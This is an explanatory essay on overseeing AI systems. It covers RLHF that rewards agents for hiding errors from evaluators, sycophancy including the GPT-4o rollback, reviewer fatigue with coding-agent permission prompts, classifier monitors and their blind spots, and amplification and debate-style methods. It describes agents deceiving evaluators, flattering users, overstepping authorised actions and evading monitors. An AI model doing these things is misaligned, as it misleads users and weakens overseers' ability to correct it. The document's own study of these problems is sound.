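People often judge AI agents without seeing everything they did. An agent may run hundreds of commands while its user reads only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows what RLHF rewards in that situation.

In their model, an evaluator sees an observation o, such as a log file, and not the full course of events s. The evaluator forms a belief B about what probably happened and judges the agent by the average value of those possibilities:

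$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\; G(s')$$

G is the true value of a course of events, and G_obs is how good it looks. The model optimistically assumes that evaluators are noisily rational, meaning they make only random errors when choosing between courses of events. With enough comparisons, ordinary RLHF then learns G_obs and trains the agent to maximize it.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that installation works half the time. A success is worth 3 points and always appears in the log. A failure with a visible error is worth −2, because the user has to clean up, and a hidden failure is worth −3, because the user doesn't know there is anything to clean up. Doing nothing is worth 0.

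An agent that leaves error messages visible earns 0.5 points on average, while one that hides them earns 0. But when the log contains no message, the evaluator can't tell a hidden failure from an installation the agent never attempted. An evaluator who believes there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure values such a log at −0.6 points. Hiding errors then appears to the evaluator to be worth 1.2 points on average, more than twice the value of the better policy, so RLHF trains the agent to hide them. In this example, leaving errors visible would look better only if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds.

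A suspicious evaluator creates a different problem. In another of their examples, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent switches on a long log that the user would rather not read. Suppose success adds 4 points and the long log subtracts 1. If the evaluator thinks there is less than a 75% chance that silence means success, the agent earns more approval by producing the log. If the evaluator is more trusting, the agent earns more approval by leaving no message, which it can do by skipping the installation altogether.

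Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation, where the evaluator overestimates the agent more, and overjustification, where the agent sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated. They proved that RLHF must produce at least one of them whenever the evaluator's observations follow predictably from events and the policy that looks best differs from the policy that is best. The reasoning starts from a simple identity:

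$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

J_obs is how good a policy looks on average, J is its true value, E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ is the average underestimate. Suppose RLHF picks a policy that has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the best policy. Then its E⁺ must be higher than the best policy's, or its E⁻ must be lower.

### Sycophancy

Evaluators can also favour bad answers even when they see everything relevant. Sycophancy, in which a language model agrees with users or flatters them when it should correct them, became an early example of a systematic error in preference data. Researchers who analysed existing human comparisons found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Other early tests found that sycophancy tended to increase with model size.

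In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, for this reason. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

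In its first statement, quoted in a 2025 forum post of the same title, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account, it described a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and because it blamed several changes at once, the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed.

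The checks before release relied on much the same kind of judgement. Most automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' ratings. It later promised to add such tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

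Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed when training makes this bias worse. Suppose a patient is sure that antibiotics will cure their flu. Under the formula for the best achievable policy, training changes the odds that the assistant agrees:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = \text{odds}_{\text{start}} \times \frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over agreeing answers}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over correcting answers}}$$

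If every agreeing answer has a reward of 1.2 and every correction has a reward of 1, a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4. An assistant that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 65% of the time after it, and one that agreed 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time. A small bias in the reward therefore does the most harm when the starting model already gives both kinds of answer fairly often.

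A few answers with very high rewards can also reverse the effect. Suppose 99% of agreeing answers receive a reward of 0.5, but the other 1% are especially charming and receive 2. Corrections still receive more on average, and with a β of 1 training makes agreement rarer. With a β of 0.1, training favours the charming answers so strongly that agreement becomes far more common. A developer who tested only weak optimisation would wrongly expect stronger optimisation to reduce agreement too.

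To measure how common this bias is, Shapira and colleagues collected factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where agreeing answers scored higher, and less common where corrections did.

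These figures describe reward models tested on prompts that the researchers designed to provoke agreement, so they are not an estimate of how often a finished assistant flatters its users. They do show that correction receives a higher reward than agreement on most such questions.

The bias may also depend on who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues suggest that it is strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answer, because a user who holds a false belief will tend to rate agreement as correct. They did not test this. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the users who wrote the questions. Independent raters would weaken the effect, but they may still prefer an answer that feels supportive.

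The researchers also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the antibiotics example, it is 0.2 points, which exactly cancels the reward's preference for agreement. Earlier work had found that similar penalties reduce sycophancy, but the researchers did not test their own version. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a policy can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. It applies only when the user's belief is false, so using it in this example requires knowing that antibiotics do not cure flu. Even then, it only keeps the assistant from becoming more sycophantic than it was before training.

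### Remedies for the reward model and for its judges

Keeping the trained model close to the starting model limits the harm from both the reward model's errors and its judges' errors. In the table of penalties above, a β of 0.2 gives 75% correct answers. But the developer can find that setting only by checking which answers are correct, since choosing by approval rate would lead to the weakest penalty. Aouad and colleagues' rule for the permitted drift doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the judges' errors are random. Stopping early also leaves a fifth of the answers wrong but convincing.

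An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models trained on the same comparisons, for example by giving each answer the lowest score. If three models score an unusual answer at 3, 2.5 and 0.5, the policy gets only 0.5 for it, so training does little to encourage similar answers. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, including a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, who write in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. Taking the lowest score works when the models make different mistakes. But if most reviewers fall for the same convincing answers, all three models will learn to score those answers highly, and even the lowest score will be high.

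Developers can also ask people to label the current policy's answers. These fresh labels correct a reward model that overrates a kind of answer it has rarely seen. In the opening example, however, fresh reviewers would approve 90% of the convincing wrong answers, confirming the reward model's mistake. OpenAI's user trial also collected fresh judgements, and they supported the release. Fresh labels correct reviewers' systematic errors only if something about the judging changes, such as how much time reviewers have, what they can see or what they know.

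Developers can instead try to correct for the judges' errors by modelling what evaluators believe. If developers know what evaluators assume when a log shows nothing, they can account for it in the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four versions of their two installation examples. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of the four, while the version that modelled beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

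In one case, the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to determine the correct reward. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so comparisons reveal only the average value the evaluator places on those two outcomes. A reward that greatly overvalues one outcome and undervalues the other by the same amount fits the data equally well, and collecting more comparisons would not reveal the error.

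When this ambiguity is absent, small mistakes in the model of evaluators' beliefs cause only small errors in the reward. But somebody must still find out what evaluators believe, which varies from person to person. The experiments avoided this problem by giving the learning system the correct beliefs. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing many quick judgements of partial evidence with a few more laborious ones in which the evaluator sees everything. For the software agent, that would mean reviewing the full record of some installations, including the error messages the agent suppressed.

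## People who approve and review the actions of AI agents

Once AI agents are in use, nobody reads the full record of most of their work. An organisation usually has a person approve some actions before the agent takes them, monitor the agent as it works, or audit a sample afterwards. In Utah's prescription pilot, physicians first approve each renewal in advance and later audit monthly. A reviewer's mistake during training affects what the system learns, while a mistake during use can let an agent delete a database that nobody can restore.

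### What an overseer needs

Suppose a physician has to approve an AI agent's renewal of a blood-pressure drug. She needs information, such as the patient's latest kidney results, and the knowledge to interpret it. She also needs a few minutes to read it, and must read the fortieth request of the day as attentively as the first. She needs the authority to refuse without being penalised for the delay. Oversight can fail if any one of these is missing.

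The way oversight is set up can leave people without the information or power they need to prevent harm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's general plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. In a test incident involving the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, a human maintainer did have that power, and their refusal stopped the worst outcome.

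### Automation bias, fading attention and lost skill

People tend to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Experts have this bias too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. The bias can occur even when the AI is not deceptive, but a model that has learned to sound convincing, like those that misled evaluators after RLHF, presumably makes it worse.

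Attention also fades when errors are rare. If one request in 200 is harmful, a reviewer who approves every request without reading it is right 99.5% of the time. She and any manager who looks only at her accuracy get almost no sign that she has stopped paying attention. Frequent requests also cause approval fatigue, in which people stop checking requests closely because they have already approved so many.

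Over months or years, overseers may lose the skill they need to judge the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how human operators get less practice and know less about the current situation as a system takes over more of a task, yet must still step in when something unusual goes wrong. A physician who has spent two years only approving an agent's prescription renewals may struggle with a patient whose case the agent cannot handle.

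Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this irony now applies to AI agents, and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence for lasting loss of skill is still indirect. It includes developers' own reports of feeling distant from code they must review, and early measurements of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether people catch fewer errors after supervising agents for a year.

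### When people and AI do better together

Having a person make the final decision does not guarantee a better one. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. A negative value in the table means the combination did worse.

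| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 |
| Same, for creating content | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| Same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| Same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one set of experiments in the analysis, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the same set, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, human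 approval becomes less useful as AI gets further ahead of people.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern with newer systems, in 420 papers on generative AI that barely overlapped with the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed a comparison with AI alone, they did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. However, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

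People may do better if they can find out when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 2024 data and found that only 10 of its 74 papers gave participants the right answer after each case. When participants saw the AI's explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

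These averages do not settle whether an agent needs a human overseer. They treat all errors as roughly equal, but an overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worthwhile if she prevents one disaster. Most controlled studies of oversight also use artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). A participant who labels 30 photographs in one sitting is in a different position from a programmer whose own files are at stake.

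### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write software and run commands on the user's behalf. In their manual modes, they ask permission before running many of those commands. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but they reject 39% of the plans it proposes.

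A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading requests, since most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it sees. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them a request they should refuse.

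Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. A classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each action, judged the same commands. The published totals determine every cell of this table:

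| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. Requiring approval from both would have caught 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught only 6. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too.

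Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue is a natural explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. People who click through prompts quickly also reach the fiftieth sooner. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they probably had less reason to be careful than someone protecting a company's database. The study came from a company that was about to make the classifier its default, so it would be worth repeating independently.

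Many users no longer review every command. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar behaviour inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that began with the word "python". Such a rule lets an agent do almost anything, because it can write any action as a Python program. Frequent prompts can therefore leave users less protected than rarer ones would.

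Both companies responded by handing most approvals to AI. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands. When it asks to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent judges the request. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted a user in manual mode. The reviewing agent approved 713 of these and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative in 4 of the refused cases and asked the user in the other 3.

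Anthropic introduced a similar auto mode as a research preview in March (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default on several plans from 14 August. A person still steps in if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

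The classifier does worse on real cases of overreach than on planted ones. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite shared history. Anthropic says that the classifier does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that someone who actually examines every command may be worse off with it.

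Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not defend against an agent that hides its intentions. Such an agent could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewing agent doesn't check its actions.

### Oversight within a budget

Time limits how many requests a person can review, even without fatigue. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request needs 6.7 hours, most of a working day, to read 200 requests, and would need 24 hours to read the 720 in OpenAI's snapshot. Reviewers of AI-written research may also run short of time, because each item takes far longer to read.

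High accuracy may not be enough either. If a reviewer catches each harmful action independently with probability c, the chance that she catches all n of them is:

$$P(\text{no misses}) = c^{\,n}$$

If an agent takes one harmful action a day, a reviewer who catches 95% of them has about a 21% chance of catching all of them over 30 days. At the classifier's 89%, the chance is about 3%. Adding a second reviewer who also catches 95%, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, would raise the chance from 21% to 93%. The testers caught little of what the classifier missed, which suggests that the 93% figure is optimistic.

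In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris thinks the more central case for scalable oversight is an AI that takes many actions, each of which a person could eventually understand, but only after a prohibitively long investigation. People often imagine scalable oversight instead as a way to supervise actions that no human could ever understand. In Shlegeris's case, the important quantity is how much human labour the organisation will spend on checking each action. Better methods detect subtler problems for the same money, or the same problems for less.

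A reviewer with eight hours for the 720 requests in the snapshot could give each one 40 seconds. If she read only the 7 that the automated reviewer refused, she could give each more than an hour, but she would read none of the 713 it approved. She might instead spend half the day on a random sample of the approved requests. At ten minutes each, she would get through 24, enough to notice a common failure but probably not a rare one.

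The amount of human review an agent needs depends on how well its errors stand out. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records and sent some of the finished work to a human reviewer. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify for a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 of only 29.6%. An organisation that chose between them by accuracy alone would have picked GPT-5.4, which needed about a third more review.

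Shlegeris also separates throughput, the number of judgements a budget can buy, from latency, the time each judgement takes. A hospital could hire more physicians to approve more renewals, but an agent that needs an answer in seconds would still have to wait for a physician to read the record. For training, it may be best to spend the budget on fewer, much more careful judgements if large models turn out to need fewer examples.

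On this view, there is less difference than there first appears between having too few experts and having none who can judge an answer. Shlegeris notes that reviewing a sufficiently subtle action would cost more than the whole AI project, so it makes no practical difference whether the review is unaffordable or impossible. He expects the early, transformative systems to be only somewhat smarter than people, so an expensive enough investigation could assess most of their actions. Giving reviewers more time helps less when they share a false belief.

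### Designing the work around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to treat the mental demands of oversight as seriously as the agent's capability. They argue that agents now produce more plans, reasoning and commands than a user can follow, and that companies then tell the user to double-check. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, developers count those approvals as success, and training then produces agents whose work is even easier to approve without thought. RLHF amplifies systematic errors through the same mechanism, and in this case the errors come from fatigue.

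Their proposals fall into six groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The overseer records her own decision before seeing the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all its changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation plants known errors to see whether the overseer catches them |
| Training and exercises | Overseers regularly do the task without AI |
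| Workload and scheduling | Overseers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Nobody reviews work whose approval benefits them |

Users' behaviour gives some support for grouping decisions. They reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of plans, so they seem more willing to engage with a few meaningful choices than with many small ones. They may also have stronger opinions about how to build their software than about which commands are safe. Approving a plan leaves the details unchecked, so a person or an automated check still has to examine the commands that carry it out.

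Planted errors could both measure an overseer's attention and give her the kind of feedback that Berger and colleagues associate with better results. However, measuring attention precisely takes many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 19 of 20 has an observed rate of 95%, but her true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. The errors must also resemble real ones, or she will learn to spot the test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working towards the measure, as Goodhart's law suggests.

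One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, often over many steps and faster than anyone can follow. Users do change their habits with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with its agents, and new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. More experienced users gave the agent more freedom, which could reflect well-founded trust or fading attention. Approval rates alone are not enough to tell which.

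Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, or aligned agents to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools help, but point out that a reviewer needs attention and skill to use an explanation, and that a wrong one can mislead her further. They regard perfectly reliable agents as unrealistic. They argue for their six groups of measures without testing them together, so nobody yet knows whether a well-supported reviewer would come close to the classifier's 89%.

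### Legal requirements for human oversight

European law relies on people being able to do this work. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to guard against risks that technical measures leave behind. Overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and interpret, disregard or override the system's output. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

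Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often cannot perform the oversight that rules of this kind require. The rules therefore give false reassurance and help agencies adopt faulty algorithms, he wrote, and blame can fall on the official who approved a decision instead of the agency that chose the system. In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, participants judged pretrial cases with and without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

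Green's proposal still gives people a say. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the decision. Article 14 lists the right abilities, including resistance to automation bias, but listing them does not ensure that reviewers have them. For a coding agent, the kind of evidence Green asks for would be the share of planted dangerous commands that reviewers refuse under realistic conditions, not a log showing that a person approved every action.

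## Breaking tasks into parts and giving evaluators AI critiques

Rest breaks and better-designed prompts help a reviewer use the judgement she already has, but they don't help if the work is too long or too technical for her to judge. Some researchers therefore propose breaking the work into questions small enough for a person to answer. Others give the reviewer an AI model's criticisms of the work. Both approaches assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it.

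### When checking is easier than producing

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) assumes that, for many tasks people care about, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The paper supports this assumption with a problem of the same kind as planning a round trip of 20 towns using only existing roads. The trip can follow about 60 million billion different orders, so finding one that works may take a very long time, but checking a proposed trip takes 20 glances at the map. Proofs in Lean and programs with thorough tests also fit the assumption, because a computer does the checking.

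Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no answer is no easier to check than to produce. If an AI model tells a physician that two drugs are safe together, she can check the "yes" only by working out the answer herself. They suggest asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to write. But the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study accepted many wrong answers that came with plausible arguments.

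An error on a single page can overturn a long report's conclusion, so nobody can safely approve the report without reading all of it. Forecasts are hard to check because the decisive evidence may come too late. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system, where each new result takes ten years to arrive.

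People disagree about whether research is easier to assess than to do. Leike and colleagues cite peer review as evidence that it is. Reviewing takes less work, but it doesn't always produce a clear verdict. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) discusses a conference paper whose four original reviewers rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

Checking an AI's work can also turn into redoing it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading the tests themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, which saves no labour.

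### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's method, iterated amplification, trains a model on answers that a person puts together from the answers to easier questions. Imagine that a hospital needs a review of a 200-page safety report on an infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs into a vein. Nobody there can judge the whole report, but somebody can break the question down:

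| Level | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Whole report | Does the report show that the pump is safe to use on our wards? |
| Chapter | Could a fault make the pump deliver too much of a drug? |
| Section | Did the engineers test every fault on their own list? |
| Page | Does the table on page 112 include a test with a low battery? |

Anyone who can read a table can answer the last question. To get from there to the first, training runs four processes at the same time:

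1. A person takes a question, asks several subquestions, reads the answers that the current model, X, gives to them, and decides on an overall answer.
2. A second model learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines the answers.
3. The imitator takes the person's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give those same answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

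At first X answers at random, so the person gets no useful help and can answer only page-level questions. X learns to copy those answers. Once X can handle pages, the person can answer questions about sections, which X then learns to answer too, and so on up the table. If each question has three subquestions, the four levels would represent the work of 40 people, and ten levels the work of almost 30,000.

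The standard for a good review comes from how the person combines the answers, not from an outside measure. For instance, she decides how many false alarms she will accept to prevent one overdose. X is supposed to learn these value judgements along with the engineering.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, using a hand-written program instead of a person. One problem resembles finding where a card ends up after a pack has gone through the same shuffle up to 63 times. To find the card's position after eight shuffles, the program splits the problem into two steps: finding where the card is after four shuffles, then finding where a card in that position ends up after four more. The model trained this way learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to break down a question, depending on the problem,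 whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of examples with correct answers. The experiment shows that the training is stable when a good way of dividing the problem exists, but not that people can find one for a safety report.

### Recursive reward modelling

In recursive reward modelling, Leike and colleagues' version, the person scores work instead of composing answers. She first trains an agent on a task she can judge alone, such as listing every passage in the pump report that mentions overdoses. That agent then helps her evaluate a second agent, which summarises the fault tests, and the second agent helps her evaluate a third, which writes the full review. Each round trains the next agent by RLHF, using a reward model learned from her assisted judgements.

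In the version of iterated amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested, the model X learns to imitate answers that the person and her assistants could already produce together. An agent trained by recursive reward modelling can find better answers than they could, provided that they recognise a good one. Recursive reward modelling therefore depends more on answers being easier to check than to produce. It also requires each assistant's task to be simpler than the task of the agent it helps to evaluate.

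Leike and colleagues compare the method to logical statements of increasing depth. Ordinary reward modelling resembles the search for an x that satisfies a condition the person can check. Adding one assistant gives:

$$\exists x\ \forall y\ \ \varphi(x, y)$$

In the pump example, x could be a review, y an objection to it, and φ(x, y) the statement that the review survives the objection. One agent proposes the review, another looks for the most damaging objection, and the person judges only whether that objection holds, so she never has to think of every possible objection. Each further assistant adds another layer of "there is" or "for all", and mathematicians can express nearly everything they care about with a finite number of such layers. But the comparison assumes that the agents find the best x and y and that the person always judges φ correctly.

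### How errors travel upwards

If a reader overlooks that page 112 has no low-battery test, the section-level answer will be that the engineers tested every fault. The chapter-level answer will then be that no fault can cause an overdose, and the final answer will be that the pump is safe. The people who combine the answers never see page 112, so they may reason perfectly from what they receive and still miss the omission.

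With three subquestions per question, the pump review rests on 27 page-level answers. If each is right with probability a, independently of the others, and a single error spoils the conclusion, then:

$$P(\text{conclusion is right}) = a^{27}$$

If each page-level answer is 99% likely to be right, the conclusion has a 76% chance of being sound. At 95%, that chance is only 25%. Having three readers answer each question and taking the majority answer would raise it to 82%, but only if their mistakes are unrelated.

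This calculation is pessimistic, since many errors won't affect the conclusion and a person may notice that two answers conflict. In the toy problems, the program returned a question mark when it received inconsistent answers. Even so, accuracy dropped slightly with each level in the shuffling problem, because an answer at one level needed several correct answers from the level below. X also remained less accurate than the combination of imitator and model it was learning from.

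Errors can also come from how someone divides the question. For example, they might not ask whether nurses can hear the pump's alarm on a noisy ward. Leike and colleagues warn that if the evaluation neglects some aspect, an agent may push it in an arbitrary direction, which is the problem of omitted attributes again. They suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for what is missing. They leave open whether small errors grow from one agent to the next or whether training can dampen them.

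*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of iterated amplification in which the person and her AI assistants also inspect the model itself during training. This additional check relies on the same assistants, so it may miss problems that they overlook.

### Supervising reasoning step by step

Solutions to mathematical problems already come in steps, so a person can grade each step instead of only the final answer. Researchers call this process supervision. The solution needs to be split into parts only once, and the model does this as it writes.

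In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on school-level word problems. Models trained on final answers alone got about as many answers right, but low rates of faulty reasoning required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI then collected about 800,000 labels for individual steps, which they described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the results:

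$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Ten steps rated 0.98 each multiply to a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. The researchers used these scores to pick one of 1,860 attempts at each problem in a harder set. The chosen attempt was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% using a reward model trained only on final answers.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) still reviews process supervision as one of the major safeguards for AI agents, but its role in training leading models is less clear. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had tried step-level rewards for its reasoning model R1 and given them up, partly because steps are hard to define outside mathematics and partly because the model could exploit an AI judge of the steps. R1 learned mainly from final answers that a program could check. Supervising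 the steps also helps only if they are the model's real reasoning, and one known failure of agents, according to Syed and colleagues, is written reasoning that doesn't reflect the actual computation.

### Sandwiching

Testing any of these methods requires a task that the supervisors can't judge but somebody else can. Ajeya Cotra proposed such a test in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the AI model's ability lies between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. The earlier medical example follows this design, since people without clinical training get advice from a model and clinicians judge it only at the end.

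Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter language model to answer 100 multiple-choice questions. One group answered specialised exam questions from a test called MMLU. The other answered questions about 5,000-word stories from a test called QuALITY, with five minutes for each question.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
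| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best method of prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model clearly did better than people alone or the model alone, but worse than the experts. They were also overconfident. When the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

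Bowman and colleagues list several reasons for caution. They showed participants the correct answer after each question, feedback that no real supervisor of a superior system would get. In each group, they also excluded one of the five participants for doing too well alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Including those participants would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. The exclusions make sense for a test of people who lack the necessary skill, but they leave only four people per task.

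In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) doubt that the MMLU participants were really supervising the model. In their reanalysis, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have simply answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

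A rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could be enough. To score 57.2% on questions with four options, a person has to know about 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If she instead trusts the model on the rest, and it gets 57.2% of them right, their combined score is 75.6%, close to the observed 75.4%. This estimate is generous, since questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too. The same calculation gives only 72% for QuALITY, where participants could ask the model for a quotation and find it in the story. People can check a quotation this way without already knowing the answer, but the simple strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

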